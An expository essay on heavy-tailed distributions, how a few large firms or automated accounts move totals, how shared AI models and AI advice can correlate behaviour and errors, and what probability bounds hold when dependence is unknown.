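In December 2004, a one-time $24 billion dividend from Microsoft raised growth in US personal income from 0.6% to 3.7%. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) gives this as an example of a single company moving a national total. If a few members of a population are large enough, its average can be unpredictable even when everyone acts independently, without imitation or shared news.

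### Power laws

Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than it does under any exponential distribution. (Under an exponential distribution, each further step of the same size divides the probability by the same factor.) The best-known heavy tails follow a power law:

P(X > x) ≈ C × x^(−α).

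Here C is a constant, and the exponent α determines how quickly large values become rare. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^α. With α = 1, half as many people exceed $2 million as exceed $1 million, and with α = 3, an eighth as many do. The Pareto distribution follows this rule exactly for values above a minimum, m.

What happens to the average depends on the largest member. Among n independent members, the largest is typically about as big as the value that one member in n exceeds, which is m × n^(1/α). If the mean is finite, the total grows in proportion to n. The largest member's share of the total therefore shrinks roughly as

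n^(1/α) / n = n^(−(1 − 1/α)).

When α is above 2, the variance is finite, and the largest member soon has little effect on the total as the population grows. The error of the average shrinks as 1/√n, as it does for yes-or-no choices, so halving it takes four times as many members.

When α is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. Khinchin's version of the law of large numbers still guarantees that the average converges to the mean, but the error shrinks only as fast as the largest member's share of the total. At α = 1.2, the error is proportional to n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many members.

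When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and the average never settles on a value, however large the sample. A classic example is the St Petersburg lottery, in which a player flips a fair coin until it lands tails and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if two, $8 if three, and so on. Each possible game length adds $1 to the expected payoff (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, …), so the expected payoff is infinite. The average payoff is typically around $10 after a thousand games and around $20 after a million.

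| Exponent α | Error of the average shrinks as | Members needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| 1.2 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |
| 1.1 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times as many |
| 1 or less | does not shrink | no number is enough |

Sums also do not approach a bell curve when the variance is infinite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, explain that sums of independent quantities with the same distribution can approach only a stable distribution. Adding independent copies of a stable quantity changes only its position and scale. The bell curve is the only stable distribution with a finite variance. The Cauchy distribution, for which α = 1, is also stable, and the average of a million independent Cauchy quantities has the same distribution as a single one.

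Chen and Wang argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that putting a limit on the losses can give misleading results. They accept that nothing in the real world has an infinite mean, because the amount of money in the world is finite. A limit may also help very little in practice. Suppose losses follow a power law with α = 1, starting at $1, and an insurer pays at most $1 billion for each. The mean payment is finite, at about $22, but estimating it with a standard error of 1% would take about 42 billion independent losses.

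The estimates of α that Chen and Wang collected are 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and nuclear accidents, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. For banks' losses from causes such as fraud and failed systems, the estimate was below 1 in six of eight business lines, but significantly below 1 in only two. The mean may well be finite in the others.

If the mean is infinite, sharing risks can make each participant more likely to suffer a large loss. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves that for independent Pareto losses with the same α of at most 1, a weighted average is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given level above the minimum. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) traces the simplest case, two losses with α = 1/2, to work from 2002. Suppose two insurers each face such a loss, with a minimum of $1 million. Alone, each has a 10% chance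 of losing more than $100 million. If they agree to split both losses equally, the chance rises to 14%, because a single huge loss now affects them both.

### One very large member

If the heights of two people add up to an unusually large number, both of them are probably tall. If their fortunes do, one of them is probably very rich and the other may have nothing special. For independent heavy-tailed quantities of the power-law type, and for very high levels x,

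P(total > x) ≈ P(largest member > x) ≈ n × P(one member > x).

*The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) confirms this numerically. The two insurers' combined loss has a 2% chance of exceeding $10 billion, and in 99.5% of those cases one insurer's loss exceeds $10 billion by itself. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) applies the principle to ruin. Small shocks ordinarily have to build up to cause ruin, but with heavy tails one large shock is enough.

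Safety bounds are weaker when a few members can make up most of the total. In the original service example, overload requires about 600 more people than expected to call independently, and the probability of that falls extremely fast as capacity rises. With a power law, the probability of an extreme total falls only as fast as the probability of one extreme member. At α = 1.2, a tenfold increase in an already high capacity makes overload only about 16 times less likely. Nair and colleagues point out that Chernoff bounds, the usual inequalities for proving that a probability is very small, do not work for heavy tails.

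### How much data is enough?

Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, calculates how many heavy-tailed observations it takes to get an average as stable as that of 30 normal observations, when both kinds deviate from their mean by the same amount on average. For α = 3, where the variance is finite, he gets 120 for Student's t distribution, which is symmetric, and 543 for a Pareto distribution. His approximation is too pessimistic, and the convergence rates in his table imply only about 45 and 60, respectively.

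Low exponents require far more observations. Taleb associates the "80/20" rule, by which a fifth of the people own four fifths of the wealth, with an α of about 1.14, and his approximation gives over a billion times as many observations as for a normal distribution. This is also an overestimate, but matching the accuracy gained by averaging 30 normal observations still takes at least a million. Averaging 30 normal observations divides the error by √30, or about 5.5, whereas at α = 1.14 the error shrinks roughly as n^(−0.12).

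Past averages are also usually too low. At α = 1.14, about 91% of members are below the mean. (Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives 92% for the 80/20 rule.) Much of the mean comes from rare, large values that a record may not contain. For a Pareto distribution, values above the level that only one observation in n exceeds contribute a share n^(−(1 − 1/α)) of the mean, the same expression as before. With n = 1,000 and α = 1.14, that share is 43%. About 37% of records with 1,000 observations contain no such value, and the expected average of those records is only 57% of the true mean. An insurer that based its premiums on such a record would probably set them too low without realizing it.

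Other distributions are easy to mistake for power laws. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) tested 24 data sets that researchers had thought might follow a power law, and ruled it out for seven. The other 17 were consistent with a power law, but this does not prove that they follow one, because small samples from other distributions often pass the test too. Two distributions can fit the same data equally well and give very different probabilities for events larger than any in the record.

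### The effective number of members

When the members' sizes are known, nobody has to estimate α. Let w₁, w₂, … be the members' shares of the total, and suppose each member grows or shrinks by a random percentage, independently of the others and with standard deviation σ. The percentage change in the total then has variance

σ² × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

For n equal members, the sum of squared shares is 1/n. So the effective number of members, meaning the number of equal ones whose total would vary as much, is

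1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

This is Kish's formula for weighted surveys in another form. If one firm produces half of a country's output and a million tiny firms produce the rest, the effective number of firms is about four. It would still be about four if two million tiny firms shared that second half.

Gabaix used this reasoning to question how economists explain recessions. The output of a large American firm typically varies by about 12% a year for reasons specific to that firm. If a million equal firms varied independently by that much, national output would vary by 12%/√1,000,000 = 0.012% a year, far less than the actual figure, which is on the order of 1%. Economists had therefore mostly looked for causes that affect all firms at once, such as oil prices or monetary policy.

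But firms are very unequal in size. Census data put the exponent for American firm sizes at about 1.06. At exactly 1, the variation in output shrinks as 1/ln(n) instead of 1/√n, and in simulations with a million firms, Gabaix found a median variation of 1.4%, which corresponds to an effective number of about 70 firms. The American economy is less concentrated than that. In 2008 it was equivalent to about 356 equal firms whose sales added up to GDP, so independent shocks of 12% would make productivity vary by about 0.6% a year. After accounting for how hiring and investment respond to productivity, Gabaix estimated that GDP would vary by 1.7%. His granular hypothesis is that shocks to large firms do not average out across the economy.

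He then tested it on yearly data from 1951 to 2008. For each of the 100 largest firms outside oil, energy and finance, he took the growth in sales per employee, subtracted the average growth of the group, and weighted the difference by the firm's sales relative to GDP. The sum of these differences explained about a third of the variation in growth of GDP per person. (The figure ranges from 24% to 48%, depending on whether he compared firms with their own industry and how many earlier years he included.)

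General Motors had a ten-week strike in 1970, and its sales fell by 31% that year. Its sales per employee grew about 20 percentage points less than its industry's. Its sales had been equal to 2.47% of GDP, and multiplying that figure by the 20-point gap gives a direct effect of about −0.5% of GDP. GDP growth that year was three points below trend. If the effects on other firms tripled the damage, as Gabaix's regressions suggest, the strike accounted for half of the shortfall.

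### Do the large firms cause the fluctuations?

Gabaix called these results provisional because it is hard to tell whether large firms move the economy or the economy moves large firms. The average correlation between the largest firms' growth in sales per employee was only 0.023, so most of the variation in any one firm's growth is specific to that firm. But small correlations add up across many firms. The combined growth rate of 100 equal firms with that correlation would vary about as much as that of 30 independent firms, and covariances would account for roughly 70% of its variance. Subtracting the group's average growth removes a shared influence only if it affects all the firms alike, or in ways that the controls capture. Firms can also be correlated because a shock to one spreads to others. When a carmaker stops production, its suppliers suffer too, so a shock to one firm can look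 like a shock to the whole economy.

*Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth* (2024) reports that the larger firms are, the more closely their growth follows that of the whole economy and of other firms their size. The assumption of independence therefore looks weaker for the largest firms, which matter most to the total.

A firm's volatility also falls steeply with its size, as Yeh (2021) found in *Can an Individual Large Firm Impact the U.S. Business Cycle?* using confidential census data on all American employers. Once this is taken into account, shocks to individual firms explain at most 15% of US fluctuations, compared with about 35% in earlier studies that assumed every firm was equally volatile. Yeh (2025), in *Revisiting the Origins of Business Cycles With the Size-Variance Relationship*, keeps the 15% figure but describes it as a lower bound.

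Other estimates are higher. *Firms, Destinations and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Mejean) examined all French firms from 1990 to 2007 and found that shocks to individual firms contributed about as much to the variation in total sales as shocks common to a sector or the country. *The Granular Role of Mergers and Acquisitions in Aggregate Fluctuations* (Basihos, 2025) attributes roughly a fifth of the variation in American growth to mergers and acquisitions alone.

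The most sceptical result comes from Mandel and Veetil (2026), whose *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations* drops Gabaix's assumption that the economy fully adjusts to one set of shocks before the next arrives. They simulated a reconstructed network of American buyers and sellers in which new shocks arrive while the old ones are still spreading, so that they partly cancel. Growth varied about a tenth as much as it would with full adjustment, so large firms would explain only a small fraction of actual fluctuations. Earlier models had found that slow adjustment amplifies shocks. Mandel and Veetil attribute the difference partly to unsold stock, which can build up in those models but not in theirs, and partly to their measuring growth instead of the level of output.

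Nobody has settled how much of the business cycle comes from large firms. The simpler claim that unequal sizes prevent independent shocks from cancelling is much better supported. Even a tenth of Gabaix's 0.6% estimate would be five times the volatility that a million equally sized firms would produce.

### A few automated accounts

A yes-or-no choice that counts once cannot be heavy-tailed, because it is never larger than 1, so the problems in this section do not arise in the original service example. They can arise if one customer can call many times, if some customers are companies calling on behalf of thousands of people, or if one call can set off a long chain of others.

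One of AT&T's 51 million long-distance customers received 375,746 calls in a single day, or about 260 a minute, according to Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. The number of calls each customer makes has a similar distribution to the number received. Nair and colleagues quote an old figure that 2% of Twitter users sent 60% of the messages.

Suppose the service still expects 10,000 calls a day, but only 4,000 of them come from its million ordinary customers, who now each have a 0.4% chance of calling. The other 6,000 come from a few automated accounts. Each account runs on half of all days, independently of the other accounts and of the customers. The capacity is still 10,600.

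| Automated accounts | Calls from each on days it runs | Standard deviation of daily total | Days with overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 200 | 1 in 750 |
| 100 | 120 | 603 | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 1,200 | 1,898 | 3 in 8 |

With ten accounts, the service is overloaded whenever six or more of them run on the same day. Each account has a 6% share of expected calls, so the sum of squared shares is about 10 × 0.06² = 0.036. The effective number of members is the reciprocal, about 28, even though the service has over a million customers who all act independently.

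Growth helps only if it brings in more accounts. If the number of people, the calls from each of the ten accounts and the capacity all rose tenfold, overload would still happen on three days in eight. A limit on calls per account would help more (see the section on keeping correlation low).

One advantage of having a few dominant customers is that the operator can ask them about their plans. If it knew each morning which of the ten accounts would run, only the ordinary customers' calls would remain uncertain, with a standard deviation of 63.

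## Do AI systems make behaviour more correlated?

The ten automated accounts in the last example could overload the service because each made 1,200 calls. An AI adviser can have the same effect even if each person calls only once, provided enough people ask it whether to call and follow its advice. AI agents that act on people's behalf may also behave alike, because many of them are copies of one model. Researchers call this reliance on the same or closely related models monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop variety, which one disease can wipe out.

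### One adviser, a million customers

Suppose an AI system gives all the service's customers the same recommendation each day, either to call or not to call. Each customer follows it with probability s and otherwise decides alone. To keep the average at 1%, the system recommends calling on 1% of days, chosen at random, and customers who decide alone call with probability 1%.

For any two customers, there is a probability of s² that both follow the recommendation, and then their choices are identical. In all other cases at least one of them decides alone, so their choices are independent. Identical choices have a covariance of p(1 − p), and independent ones have a covariance of zero. Everyone's chance of calling is p in either case, so we can simply average the two:

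Cov(X, Y) = s² × p(1 − p),

ρ = s².

If 10% of customers follow the recommendation, ρ is 0.01. The effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, so the million customers count as about 100 independent ones.

| Chance of following, s | Correlation, ρ | Ceiling on effective sample size | Expected calls when the system recommends calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 10,990 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 19,900 |
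| 10% | 0.01 | 100 | 109,000 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 4 | 505,000 |

In every row, overload happens whenever the system recommends calling, which is about one day in 100. If about 600 of the million customers follow the recommendation, their calls are enough to use up the margin.

A chatbot may also give different people different advice. If the recommendations to two people have a correlation of r instead of 1, the same argument gives ρ = r × s². How much an AI system correlates its users' behaviour therefore depends on how often they follow its advice and how similar that advice is.

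### Does AI advice make people more alike?

Most experiments on this question measure how similar people's ideas or choices become, which is related to ρ but not the same. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, collected scientific hypotheses and very short stories that people wrote alone, that an AI model wrote, or that the two produced together. They defined diversity as the average dissimilarity between two texts. If a share x of people use the AI, this is

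If a share x of a population uses an AI system, the average dissimilarity of two people drawn independently at random is (1 − x)² × (dissimilarity of two non-users) + x² × (dissimilarity of two users) + 2x(1 − x) × (dissimilarity of a user and a non-user).

The x² corresponds to the s² above. When 10% of people use the AI, only 1% of pairs consist of two users, so even if all users wrote the same story, a reader would notice little loss of variety. A total over a million people is much more sensitive, because 1% of the pairs among them is five billion.

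In the experiment, diversity generally fell as more people used the same model, and it fell fastest when they copied its text. The texts also got better on average. When the AI only suggested ideas and people wrote the text themselves, the hypotheses were more diverse than those of people working alone, and the stories slightly less so. Participants did not choose whether to use the AI. Nguyen and colleagues simulated each level of adoption by mixing texts from the different groups.

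*Doom Researching* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, who pooled 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant tendency for AI use to make ideas more alike. The tendency was stronger in narrowly defined tasks than in open-ended ones.

People can also let an AI agent choose for them. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, had GPT-4o choose between pairs of pages that 1,000 Facebook users already followed. When the agent knew nothing about the user, it had a modest tendency to choose the more popular page. Giving it a profile of the user cut this tendency by more than half, but made it narrow the range of topics among that user's pages more. In a second study, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts from lists of 150. Compared with people's own choices, an agent's choices were much less distinctive without a profile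 and more distinctive with one.

Neither change necessarily makes totals harder to forecast. An agent that narrows one person's range of behaviour makes that person more predictable without tying their behaviour to anyone else's. If agents favour popular films, a forecaster who has watched them for a while can allow for that preference. The total becomes hard to forecast when the agents' preferences change for everybody at once, for example because a company updates the model.

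When people keep the final decision, the evidence is mixed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting share prices. Participants first stated which way they leaned, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot mostly offered arguments for the side the user already favoured, yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. In a survey of 249 experts, 82% had expected it to push people further apart. The chatbot also made participants more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, so some of this convergence was towards the truth.

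By contrast, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that donation decisions did not differ whether participants had talked to a chatbot, a person or no one, even though they thought the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing.

People may also follow an AI system without becoming more like its other users. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed a dilemma with a language model and then wrote advice about it. Their advice shared more words with their own conversation than with another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But participants who had used the same provider's model did not detectably converge. In the formula, s was above zero, but r may have been low.

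None of these experiments could detect the smallest effects that matter for a total over a large population. If one person in a thousand follows a recommendation, the average choice of 1,500 participants hardly changes, but in the service example this is enough to overload the service.

### Ten copies of one model

Copies of the same model can act alike without any recommendation, as Waymo's cars did when they all requested help during the blackout. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The errors of any two copies had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

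Adding more copies did not make the markets more accurate. Markets with 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, and a single copy alone was right 70% of the time. With a correlation of 0.70, even an unlimited number of copies is equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones (1/0.70). The copies in a market could see the current price, which reflected earlier bets, but this explains only part of the correlation, because copies of the same model that answered in separate runs still had a correlation of 0.59.

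Begin and colleagues also compared models from four families. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between models from different families. Ten models with a correlation of 0.40 would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, compared with 1.4 for ten copies of one model.

They attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people prefer. The Allen Institute for AI has released versions of its Tulu 3 models from before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion parameters. The larger model's accuracy also rose from 68% to 78%.

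A high correlation between copies partly reflects consistency. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, its copies have a correlation of 1, however accurate it is. Users usually want that consistency, but it means asking a second copy the same question adds no information.

The exact figures may not carry over to today's strongest models. Most of the models tested had seven to nine billion parameters, and none had more than 70 billion. All the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, which may make shared errors more likely. Each question had only two possible answers, so any two models that were both wrong gave the same answer.

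Multiple-choice questions with more than one wrong answer can show whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of answers to such questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. In the first, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

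Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This may be because their remaining mistakes are concentrated on questions with an especially plausible wrong answer. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, since accurate models would agree on the correct answer, which the key marks as wrong.

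Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and competent human recruiters would also agree about them. The simulation shows that an applicant rejected by one firm cannot count on an independent judgement from the next. It does not show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

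### Separate programs, the same mistakes

Programs can fail together even if they have no code or training data in common. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. The calculations behind this method, called N-version programming, assumed that the versions would fail independently.

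Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. They accepted a program only if it passed 200 tests.

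In a million further tests, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures had been independent, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistake in geometry. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, but more than one program checked for only one of these angles. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

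Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how this can happen. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, meaning the share of all the programs that programmers might write that would fail on it. This is de Finetti's model again, with inputs in place of days, so the probability that two separately written programs both fail is

E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

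where p is the average failure rate. The programs therefore fail independently only if practically every input is equally difficult. A hard input acts as a common shock to every program that receives it.

For example, suppose 10% of programs fail on the hardest 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. A single program fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs would both fail on one input in a million if their failures were independent, but they both fail on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. The correlation between their failures is about 0.1.

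A majority vote among three such programs still reduces failures, from 1,000 inputs in a million for a single program to about 280. If failures were independent, it would reduce them to three. But if more than half of all programs fail on some input, adding more programs to the vote makes a wrong result on that input more likely.

The same statistical model describes copies of a language model, with θ as the chance that a copy gets a particular question wrong. In Begin and colleagues' markets, the copies were all correct or all wrong far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent.

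In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems that write software. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on 429, whereas about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made errors in one or both of the two launch conditions that involve the smallest circle enclosing three points. Many computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Programs by different tools and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

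Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but more than half of the 387 came from a single program that failed over 10,000 times. Two better programs could outvote that program. Voting hardly helped against the mistake that many programs shared. At the 95th percentile, a group of three failed 419 times and a single program 429 times. Still, 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

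### Similar models or hard questions?

Whether researchers find monoculture depends on the baseline they compare models with. Kim and colleagues' baseline ignores how difficult or misleading particular questions are. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two collections of answers in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Their baseline gives each model an ability and each answer option a difficulty, so a tempting wrong answer counts as difficult. It assumes that models answer independently once abilities and difficulties are known. Compared with this baseline, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

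This does not show that the models differ, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate the difficulties from the models' own answers. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the models looked uncorrelated because questions that all of them got wrong counted as hard. The correlation between OpenAI's models appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when all the available models are similar. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

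The choice of baseline matters for deciding what to do about shared errors. Switching to another model won't help if a question is hard for everybody, but it may if only similar models get it wrong. The baseline matters much less for estimating how often several systems will fail at once. Knight and Leveson remark that in operation it doesn't matter why programs fail on the same input, only that they do. An operator who can't tell in advance which inputs are hard has to count these failures as correlated.

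The same issue affects forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, which makes three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are 70 points too high, even if 70% was the best possible forecast. Some of the correlation therefore comes from events nobody could have foreseen.

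Spiro then looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors. On 179 questions open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict. But they also moved towards the actual outcomes, and after allowing for this, Spiro detected no influence from the models (p = 0.36).

This is weak evidence that people are unaffected. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy these models, because the forecasters were much more accurate. The models are now old, and people who use a better one, or who know less about a subject, have more reason to copy it.

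Spiro also found that the models were overconfident on largely the same topics as the community had been before ChatGPT existed. This comparison covers only five topics. If the pattern holds up, the models may have learned these errors from people, in which case relying on the models would reinforce an existing correlation.

### Agents that settle on a convention

AI agents that interact can become correlated even if each one, tested alone, chooses at random. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play a game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if their letters matched and lost points if not. Each agent could see the results of its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

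At first, few pairs matched. But agents tended to repeat names that had worked and drop those that hadn't, so names that were slightly more common became more so. With three of the four models, the whole group was using a single name by about the 15th round, and the fourth took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, in about as many rounds per agent. Because every agent then made the same choice, a larger group would not have made the outcome any easier to forecast.

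Some names also won more often than others, even with models that showed no significant preference in their first choice. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents responded to their memories. In games with two names, agents' first and second choices were balanced, but by their third they had begun to favour one name, because they responded differently to equivalent records of wins and losses depending on which name was involved. A developer would have missed this preference by testing single agents without any history, but could have measured it by running the whole group many times, and so forecast the winner more accurately.

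The experiment used models from 2024 and earlier and a game that rewards agreement, so agents with other tasks may not converge as readily. A convention that does form can also change suddenly. Ashery and colleagues took groups that had long agreed on one name and added agents that always used another. With too few of these agents, the group never fully switched, but above a critical number everyone adopted the new name. The critical number depended on the model and on which name the group was already using. It could not have been estimated from the choices recorded before the new agents arrived, because those choices were all the same.

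## What can be proved about a total when the correlation is unknown?

An operator who cannot measure how customers' choices are related can still prove upper limits on the probability of overload. These limits depend on what the operator assumes. In each row of this table, the operator expects 10,000 calls a day and can handle 10,600.

| Assumption about customers | Inequality | Highest possible probability of overload |
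|---|---|---|
| Independent, each with a known variance | Bernstein | 0.00000002 |
| Independent, each choice between 0 and 1 | Hoeffding | 0.49 |
| Zero correlation between any two | Cantelli | 0.027 |
| Average correlation of 0.0001 | Cantelli | 0.74 |
| None | Markov | 0.94 |

The second row looks out of place, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes independence and still gives a much weaker limit than Cantelli's, which doesn't.

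### Two inequalities for independent people

Bernstein's and Hoeffding's inequalities both apply Markov's limit, the mean divided by the level, to e^(uS) instead of the total S, where u is any positive number:

P(S ≥ s) ≤ E[e^(uS)] / e^(us).

Since S is a sum over people, e^(uS) is a product with one factor per person. If the factors are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, so we can calculate the mean for each person separately and multiply the results. The last step is to choose the u that gives the lowest limit.

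Bernstein's inequality uses each person's variance. If the total has variance σ², the probability that it is at least t above its mean is at most

exp(−t² / (2(σ² + t/3))).

With σ² = 9,900 and t = 600, the bound is about 1.8 in 100 million. The exact probability is 1.1 in a billion, so the bound is about 16 times too high, but using it requires very little extra capacity. *Large deviation inequalities for sums of indicator variables* (Janson, 2016) surveys bounds of this kind and shows they also hold when people have different chances of calling.

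Hoeffding's inequality uses only the fact that each choice lies between 0 and 1. Its limit is exp(−2t²/n), or exp(−0.72) = 0.49 for the service. A choice between 0 and 1 can have a variance of up to 1/4, as a coin toss does, and a million coin tosses have a standard deviation of 500. Their total is at least 600 above the mean, or 1.2 standard deviations, about 11.5% of the time, so any limit that covers coin tosses as well as rare calls must be at least that high. Bernstein's limit is much lower because it uses the information that calls are rare.

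### Independent pairs, dependent crowd

Cantelli's inequality is the one-sided version of Chebyshev's and needs only the variance of the total:

P(S is at least t above its mean) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²).

If every pair of customers has zero correlation, σ² is 9,900, as it is under independence, and the limit is 0.027. Some such populations nearly reach this limit, so a crude inequality doesn't explain the gap between 0.027 and one in a billion.

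Suppose that on one day in 45, exactly 10,660 people call, and on the other 44 days exactly 9,985 do. Each day a lottery picks who the callers are. The mean is (10,660 + 44 × 9,985)/45 = 10,000, so everyone has a 1% chance of calling. The variance of the total is

(1/45) × 660² + (44/45) × 15² = 9,680 + 220 = 9,900.

The covariances must therefore add up to zero. Under the lottery, every pair of customers has the same covariance, so each covariance is zero. For yes-or-no choices, this means any two customers are independent. The service is still overloaded on 2.2% of days, about 20 million times as often as if all customers were mutually independent.

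Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, prove the exact worst case for people who are independent in pairs and equally likely to say yes. It is constructed the same way, by drawing the total first and then picking the callers at random. For the service, their formula gives overload on 2.67% of days, practically the same as the bound from Cantelli's inequality. In this worst case, the total is 10,601 on the overloaded days and 9,983 or 9,984 on the rest.

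Their formula also shows that zero correlation guarantees little about extreme events. It allows a probability of about one in 100 million that all one million people call on the same day. Zero correlation alone therefore can't guarantee that the chance of calls exceeding any capacity below one million is at most one in a billion.

The variance of the total depends only on pairs of customers and the average of e^(uS) depends on groups of every size, but there are quantities in between, such as the fourth power of the total's deviation from its mean. If every group of four customers is independent, the average of this fourth power is the same as under full independence, about 294 million. Dividing by 600⁴ limits the probability of a deviation of 600 or more to 0.0023, a twelfth of the limit from pairwise independence.

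### The worst kind of dependence

With an average correlation of 0.0001, the variance of the total is about a million and Cantelli's limit rises to 0.74. A population can come close to this limit too, if 10,601 people call on about 73% of days and roughly 8,340 on the others.

Without any assumption about dependence, the only limit on the probability of more than 10,600 callers is Markov's, which is 10,000/10,600, or 0.94. A population reaches this limit if 10,601 randomly chosen people call on 94.3% of days and nobody calls on the other days. Janson remarks that "nothing can be said in general" about dependent yes-or-no choices, because the sum of n such choices can have any distribution over the whole numbers from 0 to n.

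This worst case has an average correlation of only 0.0006. If all customers instead copied one person, the correlation would be 1, but the service would be overloaded on just one day in 100, because a million calls would fall on each overloaded day. For a given average number of calls, overload is most frequent when the calls are spread over as many barely overloaded days as possible.

The same thing happens with amounts of money. Take two losses that are each equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million. The chance that they add up to at least $1.9 million is 0.5% if they are independent and 5% if they are always equal. It reaches 10% if, whenever one is above $900,000, the other brings the total to exactly $1.9 million. *Model-free bounds on Value-at-Risk using extreme value information and statistical distances* (2016) recounts that Makarov and Rüschendorf found the exact worst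 case for two quantities with known distributions, but that the standard extension to three or more can overstate the risk.

Knowing which customers are likeliest to call improves the bound slightly. Suppose 5,000 customers call every day. Overload then requires at least 5,601 calls from the others, who are expected to make 5,000, so Markov's inequality bounds the probability of overload at 5,000/5,601, or about 0.89. Ramachandra and Natarajan credit Rüger with the general version from 1978, which sets aside the likeliest callers and is exact when calls can depend on each other in any way.

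### Dependence within small groups

Strong limits return if the operator can say who might depend on whom. In the simplest case the customers are couples, and each person may depend on their partner in any way at all but on nobody else. Put one partner from every couple in group A and the other in group B. Each group then consists of 500,000 independent people, and the total is A + B. Because the exponential function curves upwards,

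e^(u(A+B)) ≤ ½e^(2uA) + ½e^(2uB),

and the operator can bound each term on the right as if everyone were independent.

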